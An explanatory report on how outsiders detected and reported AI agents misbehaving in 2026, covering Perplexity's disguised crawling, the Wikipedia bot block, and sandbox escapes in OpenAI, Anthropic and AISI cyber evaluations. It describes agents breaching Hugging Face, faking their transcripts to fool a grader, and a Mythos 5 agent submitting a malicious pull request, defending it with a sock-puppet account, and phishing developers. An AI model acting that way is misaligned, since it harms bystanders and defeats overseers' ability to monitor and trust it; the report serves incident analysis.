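Some recipients draw conclusions about the agents from the emails they get. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*, based on a New York Times report, quotes Cameron Berg, who runs a non-profit that investigates whether AI could be conscious. An agent calling itself Isabella Cognita offered him its "first-person access" to the subject. Berg said he had received quite a few such emails and that the systems seem to have "some sort of autonomous interest" in their own experience.

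The emails he received are poor evidence for this, because the senders chose him for his subject. Smith writes about internet history, and his first email came from an agent that claimed to practise "internet archaeology". Journalists got story tips and offers of fact-checking. Nearly all the emails Sebo received opened with a reference to his research, and most went on to ask for money. Agents that search the web for people to write to and open by mentioning their work will email a consciousness researcher about consciousness even if they have no particular interest in it.

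A better test would count the topics of every email sent by a large group of agents, including emails to people who had never written about AI. iLands could do this with its own records, but somebody would still have to separate the topics the agents chose from those their users had asked for. Isabella Cognita also claimed to run on Claude Opus 5, which Berg could not check from the email.

### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

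On Wikipedia, recipients can compare what they see, because every edit is public and volunteers review one another's work. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing articles there, including one on Constitutional AI, a method for training models. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, operated the account. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the account disclosed its use of AI on its user page, and editors at first accepted some of its changes.

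Around 6 March, somebody flagged one article as probable AI output. Editors had found the edits suspiciously consistent, according to *Wikipedia bans AI-written content, bot hits back with angry blog posts* (Arora, 2026). When they asked, the account confirmed that it was an agent. It also admitted that it hadn't applied for the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, and said the rules could plausibly be read to allow this. An administrator blocked it.

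The agent then wrote about the affair on its own blog. In a 12 March post called "The Interrogation", it complained that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its topics, and that it could no longer reply to them. It also objected that an editor had tried to shut it down with the kind of string that people had pasted on MJ Rathbun's pages to make Claude refuse. The agent accepted that the block was fair, and in one post it considered whether it had talked itself into ignoring the rule, although headlines described the posts as furious. It did not portray anyone as a villain, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it researched any editor's private life.

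Wikipedia's older rule on bot approval must have been the reason for the block. Several reports attribute the block to the new ban on AI-written articles, but that ban took effect on 20 March, and the blog post from 12 March already describes the block.

Jacobs, the agent's operator, admitted that he had probably suggested the posts about the ban, according to tportal's *Izbacili chatbota iz Wikipedije, ovaj počeo prigovarati na blogu*, a Croatian report that draws on Gizmodo. That makes the posts at least partly directed, though the case first looked like a second agent retaliating after a rejection. The agent wrote that it had picked its article topics itself. The editors couldn't have learned of Jacobs's role from the posts, and it came out because journalists knew who he was and could ask him.

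### What a server log shows

Most visits by agents leave only a line in a log, not a message or an edit. When a browser or program requests a page, the web server usually records it. A site's operator sees roughly the following.

| Entry | What it reveals | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The network that sent the request, such as a home connection or a data centre | The agent may use a rented server, a relay or its user's own connection |
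| Declared name ("user agent") | What the visiting program calls itself, for example Chrome or a named AI crawler | The sender can write anything here |
| Time and page requested | How fast the visitor moves and what it looks at | A careful program can slow down |

Website operators can't rely on the name a visitor gives unless they can verify it. Some AI companies publish the IP addresses their programs use, so an operator can check whether a visitor that identifies itself as ChatGPT comes from an OpenAI address. This check catches other programs that use ChatGPT's name, but it can't find an OpenAI agent that identifies itself as Chrome.

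A bulk crawler, which copies pages for a search index or a training set, is fairly easy to spot because it often requests thousands of pages in quick succession. An agent acting for a user may fetch only the page the user asked about. If it drives an ordinary browser, it loads images and scripts as a person's browser would. If it runs on the user's own computer, it also has the user's IP address and may be logged in to their account, so its visit looks to the site's operator like a customer's.

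Site owners use robots.txt, a text file, to list which programs should stay away from which pages. A crawler is supposed to read the file first and comply, but nothing enforces this. Under the 2022 technical standard for robots.txt, the rules are not a form of access control. The standard was written for crawlers, and a dispute between two companies centers on whether it also applies to a program that fetches one page because a person has just asked about it.

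### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare protects websites from unwanted traffic, which lets it see requests to many sites. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity, a company whose AI answers questions by looking things up online, of disguising its visits to websites. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had told it not to.

To test whether Perplexity obeyed instructions to stay off a website, Cloudflare set up sites on several new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt files to tell all programs to keep out. When it asked Perplexity about the domains, it got detailed descriptions of what was there. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests came from a program identified as Chrome on a Mac, using addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It put this traffic at 3 to 6 million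 requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared program. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's program read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the disguised program.

Perplexity answered that its program isn't a crawler because it fetches a page when a user's question needs it, as a browser would. It also accused Cloudflare of counting traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, as Perplexity's own.

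The second reply casts doubt on the daily totals, because Cloudflare had to infer from technical similarities that millions of requests on other people's sites came from one company. It casts much less doubt on the test, since hardly anyone else knew the domains existed and Perplexity described their contents when asked. The first reply is stronger. Cloudflare's staff had asked about those pages, so each visit in the test was of the kind that Perplexity defends. But this reply doesn't explain why a program with a legitimate reason to visit a site would identify itself as Chrome after the site had blocked it under its own name.

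Anyone with a new domain can repeat this test for a few dollars. Measuring how many agents visit websites without identifying themselves is far harder, because those agents look like human visitors and each estimate depends on a method of guessing which visitors are agents.

### An agent's view of the barriers

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints two emails that describe this from the agents' side. An agent called Tenner wrote that its operator had given it a server, a digital wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to reach $10, on the condition that it never claim to be human when someone sincerely asked. It reported that image puzzles kept it off several sites, that GitHub refused its IP address because it belonged to a data centre, and that Hacker News let it register but hid its posts.

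Tenner complained that sites refuse a program that declares itself just as they refuse one that doesn't, which rewards concealment. This part of the argument holds up, although Schneier calls the emails only "vaguely coherent" and the agents took the measurements themselves. Most of the barriers on Tenner's list depend on an address or the age of an account, regardless of what the visitor calls itself. Schemes that let agents sign their requests are meant to change this.

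The other agent had surveyed sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums. Of the 477 forums that responded, 257 required an application, and eight of those hid a trap in the form, much like punkpeye's robot emoji. The largest forum tells bots to ignore everything else and answer a sum. Another form contains an instruction in characters that don't appear on the screen, so only a program would read it. The agent wrote that it applied to none of them.

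The survey shows that a site's operator may learn little from an agent's visit. The agent read hundreds of forms through a public interface, so each forum's logs would have contained only a routine request or two. The people who set the traps would have had no sign that an agent had found the traps and was sending its results to a security writer. The agent also can't know how many traps it missed.

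### Wikimedia searches its own records

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, looked for agents after reports that OpenAI's had misbehaved elsewhere, and published its findings on 5 October 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, agents that the foundation attributes to OpenAI had made edits without the approval that bots need. In some of these edits, the agents tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to do this with Etherpad, a public note-taking service that the foundation hosts. Others wrote notes there about their tasks.

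Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation as saying that almost all the edits were tests on pages that general readers don't see. This helps explain why volunteers who caught TomWikiAssist within about a week did not raise the alarm about these edits. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, and it published a list of the edits for others to examine.

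Wikimedia also reported that heavy automated traffic from these agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Servers are overloaded by the combined traffic of all their visitors, so months later it is hard to tell how much any one visitor contributed. Wikimedia also has to use its limited funds to pay for the capacity to serve such traffic.

When an agent uses a Wikimedia citation tool to fetch a page from another site, that site records a visit from Wikimedia. The site's operator would see a familiar and welcome address in the log and would have no reason to suspect an agent.

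## When agents broke into other people's systems, who noticed first?

The Wikimedia Foundation went looking for agents because it had heard that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved elsewhere. Hugging Face had no such warning when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Its own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out a week before OpenAI found out what they had done.

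### What Hugging Face saw

According to Dubach's summary of the company's technical timeline, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the ones its customers use, on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort through security signals. The software flagged a break-in because several signals fitted together, though none was enough on its own.

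Somebody had uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes datasets. From there the intruder collected passwords and keys and used them to move through several internal systems over the weekend. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the public models. The company's list of fixes included an alert that reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

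Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion. It was right that software had done the work, but as with MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity, that did not show who wanted it done. The company wrote that it did not know which model was involved. It considered a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules, or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models with some of their safeguards switched off, and the model that did most of the damage had never been released.

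Given this evidence, it was sensible for Hugging Face to report the attack to the police. According to The Decoder, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that OpenAI's models were responsible. When OpenAI came forward on 21 July, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Shambaugh had similar trouble when the chatbots he asked to research his case kept stopping. Other bystanders will probably meet the same obstacle. A reader of Hugging Face's notice asked what a small company without powerful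 hardware should do, which is a fair question, since most victims will be less well equipped than a company that hosts AI models.

Hugging Face eventually got unusually good evidence for a bystander. Its later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company reconstructed them from logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox. The logs recorded the agents' actions step by step, starting two days before they got in.

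Such evidence supports some conclusions about the agent's aims. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. That describes its conduct well, but the logs gave little indication of why it entered Hugging Face's systems at all.

### How OpenAI found out

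OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally, and they found flaws in it that let them reach the internet starting on 8 July.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public notice of the break-in, but only as a customer worried that its own data might be affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July.) On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own research systems, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. OpenAI writes that nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.

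OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection a day later. The agents had been storing files in somebody's account on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own clean-up. It also told OpenAI that it had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account during its investigation.

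Hugging Face knew what had happened but not who was behind it, even though its records contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control but had not yet learned whom they had attacked. The alert that made OpenAI investigate came from its own systems, so it would probably have found the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. In that case, Hugging Face would have had intruders for longer and would have learned of them by email from OpenAI.

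The discovery delay was nine days, from the first access on 11 July to 20 July. But OpenAI should have been less surprised than that delay implies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI's own dates support this.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
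- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and to the message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and knocked it out, staff found that somebody had taken over its administrator rights. They took it offline, restricted what agents could do with it, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

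The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize at the time that the message board was significant. So people who could have stopped the agents had known for weeks how they behaved, but not that they would attack another company.

Agents had also accessed Hugging Face in May, before the July attack. On 13 May, an OpenAI agent in a training run tried to find a file it needed by using a Hugging Face login token that a user had accidentally made public. On 26 May, agents used six more such tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay to the web there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face's July notice covers only the July break-in, so it is unclear whether the company noticed the earlier access. It would have been hard to spot because the agents used customers'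 valid tokens.

OpenAI is the only source for most of these dates. It had an interest in showing that it reacted quickly once it understood, and nobody outside the company has checked whether anyone there suspected the link before 20 July. But a company trying to hide its failings would probably not have published the decision of 27 June.

### What the transcripts added

OpenAI let three outsiders read what the agents had written during their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

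Hugging Face had seen a single campaign run by a swarm. According to METR, about 1,200 agents had found the message board, each with its own task, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, had set up the main board to ask for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. A later agent with the same task gave other agents hundreds of assignments. The agents divided up the work, shared stolen credentials, and developed conventions for telling one another to wait or stop.

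METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports said they broke in to steal the answers to their test, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret code, or "flag", that each had to submit as proof of success. They believed the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

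OpenAI's own report instead describes agents that inferred Hugging Face might hold "models, datasets, and solutions" useful for their tasks. Both accounts could be true of different agents among the 700, and METR only says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the grader. But of the two, only METR's account explains why agents that could already produce the right answers kept hacking for days.

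The transcripts also give evidence of how the agents regarded their actions, which Hugging Face's server logs could not have shown. In late July, Fortune suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that many looked for ways to hide how they had got their flags.

In MJ Rathbun's case, the worry was that an operator could edit the transcripts, but here the agents tampered with them. They studied how to alter or delete their own records and found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful, small-scale fakery. This doesn't overturn the main findings, which rest on hundreds of agents and on the message board as well. But a transcript from a capable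 agent now needs checking against a record the agent could not reach, much as one from an operator does.

METR's investigation had limits that affect what it can show about who noticed first. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's internal response and the incidents in May. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts therefore give a good account of what the agents did, but they don't show how OpenAI handled the warnings.

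### Three organisations that noticed nothing

Anthropic started searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into other organisations' real systems. Four of the six runs had got into the same organisation's systems, so three organisations were affected.

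The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional target and found the real company instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

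The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July, so the longest discovery delay was roughly three to four months. The runs had already ended by then.

Anthropic writes that the two organisations it reached "had not previously detected the activity or contacted us". It was still trying to reach the third when it published this on 30 July. Further down, it says that the affected organisations hadn't detected anything, but what it knew then supports this for only two of them. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations, so outsiders can't ask them. The lack of contact is weak evidence that they noticed nothing, because an organisation that spotted the break-in would have seen a stranger using a weak password, with nothing to suggest that the stranger was Claude.

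Claude got in with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and using pages that required no login. Organisations that leave such gaps probably don't watch their logs closely either, which would explain why these ones missed the intrusions. In the third incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into. To the owners of the others, the scan would have looked like the automated probing that internet servers constantly receive.

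In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a scanner at a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude collected that company's credentials and used them to get further in. PyPI handled the package like any other malware, and the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. PyPI learned that an AI model had written the package when Anthropic got in touch. Anthropic doesn't identify which of the three organisations it couldn't reach, so it's unclear whether the security company had noticed.

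A victim who had caught all of this would still not have known how each model responded to evidence that its target was real, which is what alignment researchers care about most. The stolen data looks much the same from the outside in each case. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its computer's clock showed 2026. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that the system it had entered was real.

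Anthropic calls its review proactive and lists this among the differences from OpenAI's case. The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but Anthropic acknowledges that it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, which followed an investigation that led to Hugging Face. A bystander's detection of one break-in probably helped uncover, within two weeks, break-ins at three other organizations that had noticed nothing.

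### The student who argued with an agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that same week. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

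Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which draws on AISI's full technical report, explains how the agent picked its target. The agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a repository whose name matched a keyword in it. The repository led it to a developer whose email domain matched an entry in its own network records. It concluded that planting malicious code in this developer's software would get the code onto a machine inside the exercise. This conclusion was wrong, and the people it targeted had no connection to AISI.

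The agent opened a pull request on the developer's project, myNetwork, that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who noticed the malware as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, who posted a warning for the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, rewrote the code to look harmless, and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. Then a second account, also controlled by the agent, joined the thread and posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

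Demir began to doubt himself when two people disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. Demir also found a second trap, an issue on another of the developer's projects that contained hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding agent. AISI's summary mostly credits the maintainer who refused the code, but Demir had warned the maintainer beforehand.

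Demir did not know he was arguing with software. He thought he had caught a clever human hacker until AISI contacted him, according to OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, which reprints part of a Reuters report. On GitHub, a persistent liar with two accounts looks the same whether a person or a model is typing, and he could recognise malware without knowing which it was.

He had stopped the attack, but the agent tried other methods. It also sent phishing emails to two developers and left public notes on GitHub for other agents working on the same exercise. Some of those agents found the notes and used the first agent's accounts. GitHub suspended one account for hosting malicious code, and the agent filed an appeal. The agent had spent 34 hours on myNetwork alone.

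AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions on new accounts. Staff began reading the transcripts within minutes, found the pull request, and shut everything down within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so AISI discovered it within about three days. Demir's warning helped to expose the activity if the traffic the team noticed came from the agent's attempts to create extra accounts to argue with him, but AISI's summary isn't detailed enough to establish this.

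Demir's case also shows how little a bystander can learn about a machine's state of mind, since even AISI, with the full record, isn't sure. In a passage of its technical report quoted by Willison, AISI calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people. SC Media reports that the model's reasoning seemed to treat the situation as real at some points and as part of the exercise at others. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026), that the incident "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". That fits what the agent did to Demir, though it is unclear whether the agent thought Demir was a real person.

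AISI's explanation starts with the task, which was hard and, in a number of runs, came with the wrong instructions, so the agent believed it could not succeed by the intended route. Similarly, OpenAI's message board started with an agent that had an impossible task, and two of Anthropic's three incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its fictional target. The common factor seems to be a stuck agent with a way to reach the internet, although AISI saw similar behavior in some runs where the instructions were correct. None of the people whose systems were broken into could have worked this out.

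### When the operator knew and the victim did not

At Hugging Face, the hard part was working out whose agents they were. A different problem came to light in September, when Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. OpenAI then confirmed the story and conceded that it should be more open about such incidents, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) on the weekend of 5 September.

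Nolan (2026), in Fortune, stresses that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. If they are right, the discovery delay had ended long before the public heard about the incident. The remaining delay was in disclosure, which depends on the company's choices rather than the quality of its alarms.

Australia also had to wait to be told about an incident on its Medicare portal, the government's website for public health insurance. The incident took place in June 2026, but OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. OpenAI was therefore unaware for at least a month, and the government may have been unaware for at least two. These dates don't show whether the portal's staff noticed something odd in June. Staff could have filed it as one more attempted intrusion, as a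 victim without logs like Hugging Face's probably would.

### Who noticed first

The table measures the discovery delay from the first known act against the bystander to the day the operator or developer understood that its own agents were responsible. It excludes the time the operator then took to tell anybody.

| Incident in 2026 | First to notice | Discovery delay | How the affected party learned that an AI company's agent was behind it |
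|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 9 days | Compared evidence with OpenAI on 20 July |
| Storage account on another platform, 9–13 July | OpenAI, 19–20 July | About 11 days | Probably from OpenAI |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Up to 3–4 months | Anthropic told two on 27 July and was still trying to reach the third |
| Malicious package on PyPI (part of the Anthropic case) | PyPI's automatic checks, after about an hour | Unknown, as Anthropic gives no date | From Anthropic |
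| myNetwork, 25–28 July | Sinan Can Demir, a passer-by | At most about 3 days | From AISI |
| German wiki, earlier in the year | Unclear | Unknown, but staff reportedly knew for weeks before the story broke | Unclear |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in August, unless the portal's staff saw something | At least 1 month | From OpenAI, in September |

Outsiders noticed first at Hugging Face, at PyPI and in the myNetwork thread on GitHub, and in each case something alerted them. Hugging Face had good monitoring, and the intruder's activity was very conspicuous. PyPI routinely checks packages for malware. In the GitHub thread, the agent's plan could only work if a person agreed to it, so the agent had to show the malware to people who might read it. The organisations in Anthropic's case apparently had no similar alert. Claude needed nothing from anyone there and took what it was after through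 access that was already open.

This suggests a rough rule that bystanders notice an agent when it needs their cooperation, and otherwise only when they have decent alarms. That is why maintainers and people who receive email have discovered so much. Seven incidents are too few to prove the rule, and four of them involve OpenAI's agents. But it does explain why Shambaugh, an unpaid volunteer, knew about his agent within hours, while organisations with several hundred rows of data to protect learned about the agents in their systems from Anthropic.

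The list also has a bias that is hard to correct. A break-in that nobody notices appears on it only if the operator searches its transcripts and publishes what it finds, so the table surely misses some. Some victims may also have noticed a break-in and called it a hack without ever learning that the hacker was an agent. Hugging Face worked out that an agent was responsible, but it might never have learned whose if OpenAI hadn't asked it to cancel those credentials. The table therefore shows how some cases came to light, but not how often agents break into things.

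Operators were bad at noticing the harm itself. OpenAI's alert concerned strange activity in its own network, and AISI's concerned traffic through Tor. Neither alert concerned the people the agents were attacking, and a more discreet agent might not have set off either. The transcripts had contained evidence of the attacks all along. Once AISI's staff opened them, they found the malicious pull request within an hour. Anthropic's oldest cases had been in its files since April, and it needed one day to find the first of them and another to find the rest.

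## How can a bystander report an agent and find out who runs it?

A bystander's report is most useful when it prompts the agent's operator to search their own transcripts, because operators who do this tend to find the evidence quickly, as AISI and Anthropic did. But bystanders rarely know who the operator is, so they have to report to someone who might know, such as the platform, the model's developer or a public authority, or else report publicly and hope the operator reads it.

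### What a platform can do

GitHub's terms of service already make a person responsible for every agent's account. They forbid accounts that software registers by itself but allow "machine accounts", which a human sets up to run automated tasks. That person accepts the terms, provides a valid email address and is responsible for the account's actions, even if several people direct it. The current terms took effect in April 2026, two months after the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but the rule on machine accounts is much older.

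Someone was responsible for crabby-rathbun, but outsiders couldn't see who. GitHub doesn't require a real name for a free account, so the company itself may have had little more than an email address and login records.

The agent had published its post on GitHub's own web hosting, so the attack probably also broke GitHub's acceptable use policies, which ban defamatory material and harassment. According to GitHub's *Reporting abuse or spam*, a user can open the offending account's profile and click "Block or Report", or report a single issue, pull request or comment. Projects can also let people report content directly to their maintainers, but this would not have helped Shambaugh because he is a maintainer himself.

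GitHub has discretion over whether to remove the content or suspend the account. The complainant doesn't learn who the operator is in either case, and a suspension can make the operator harder to identify because it may hide the public record that Shambaugh used to chart the agent's activity. A suspension also doesn't stop the agent, because its operator can open another account with a different email address.

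Email and web traffic have rougher equivalents. The recipient of an email can report the sending account to its provider. A website operator who finds a strange visitor in the logs can look up the owner of its internet address through the registries that assign addresses, which also publish a contact for reporting abuse. In both cases, the report goes to a company that can cut off its customer but normally won't name them.

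### What a developer can do

The large AI developers accept reports of misuse through web forms or dedicated email addresses. Unless the model that wrote the attack on Shambaugh ran on the operator's own hardware, the text passed word for word through some company's service. If a bystander sends the exact text and the time of publication, staff could search any logs they still have for a distinctive sentence and find the customer, which GitHub can't do.

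Shambaugh didn't know which company to ask. He could have complained to every developer whose model OpenClaw supports, but all except one would have found nothing, and even that one would have seen only part of the agent's conduct because the operator habitually switched providers. In his first post, Shambaugh stressed that no central actor can shut these agents down, because they run on a mixture of commercial and open models, using software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

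A developer that finds the customer can close the account, but the operator can then switch to a competitor's model by changing a setting. The developer might achieve more by forwarding the complaint to the customer without telling the bystander who the customer is. Shambaugh wanted the operator to check on the agent and was happy for them to stay anonymous, so a forwarded message would have given him most of what he asked for.

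### Emergency teams and the police

Most countries have a computer emergency team, a public body that collects reports of attacks on computer systems and warns others who may be at risk. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does this work. The malware that Sinan Can Demir found and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would clearly fall within its remit, but an insulting blog post or an email from an agent looking for work would not.

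Such a team can compare reports from victims who don't know one another. Outsiders can sometimes do this without a team. In May 2026, somebody attacked RubyGems, the registry for software written in the Ruby language, with hundreds of malicious packages, and the registry had to pause new sign-ups. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. They pointed to code that looked machine-written and to packages with "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating. The names alone are weak evidence because anyone can put "oai" in a package name, but only OpenAI can check them against its own records.

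In theory, the police are the strongest route because they can compel companies to hand over records. Hugging Face went to the FBI before it knew whose agents had attacked it. An individual with a harassment complaint will probably get less attention. A reader of Shambaugh's fourth post, signing as Miss Kitty, wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots to insult her with her own personal details. She said that she had closed whole accounts because of it, that the police weren't equipped to deal with the problem, and that websites didn't care. Nobody has verified her story, but people can close their own accounts without anyone's help.

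### Going public

The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of harm involving AI. It lists the matplotlib case as an incident in which an agent "allegedly" published an accusatory post, and it reproduces Shambaugh's second post. An entry helps researchers find a case later, but the database has no power to investigate and doesn't put anyone in touch with the operator.

It also seems less well known than it could be. On 14 November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and linked to Shambaugh's first post. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

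Publicity is the only route known to have reached MJ Rathbun's operator, who answered about six days after the attack. But the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes the harm to Shambaugh's privacy as tremendous. Going public also sends more readers to the agent's accusation. It worked partly because an agent attacking a volunteer was news in February, so people who post about later attacks can't count on press coverage.

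### Laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the AI law that comes closest to giving bystanders a way to report an agent. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Whoever files a report must explain why the event qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

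Hardly any bystander will have seen an event that qualifies. The law covers four kinds.

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
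- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Shambaugh fits none of these. The first three require physical harm or enormous damage. The fourth doesn't, but it covers deception of the developer, which only the developer is likely to see. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have seen OpenAI's agents tampering with their transcripts, and even if it had, a lawyer could dispute whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased. A "frontier model" must also have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and a bystander who doesn't know which model is involved can't tell whether it did.

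New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 and has a similarly high threshold. The main difference for this purpose is that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days SB 53 normally allows.

The European Union's AI Act offers a broader route, because anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken it can complain to the national authority that supervises products on the market. The complaint doesn't have to involve a "serious incident", the kind that providers of high-risk systems must report themselves, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or certain breaches of fundamental rights. But the Act has no rule against an agent writing something unfair about a person. The provision most likely to help requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know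 they are dealing with an AI. MJ Rathbun's profile made that fairly plain, but Kai Gritun's GitHub account didn't, so a maintainer in Europe might have had grounds to complain about it. However, it's unclear who counts as the provider when an operator assembles an agent at home from free software and a rented model.

### Older laws fit better

Laws written before agents existed are often more useful, because their thresholds concern what happened to the victim.

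| Law | What an outsider can do | A defamatory post by an agent | An unsolicited email from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
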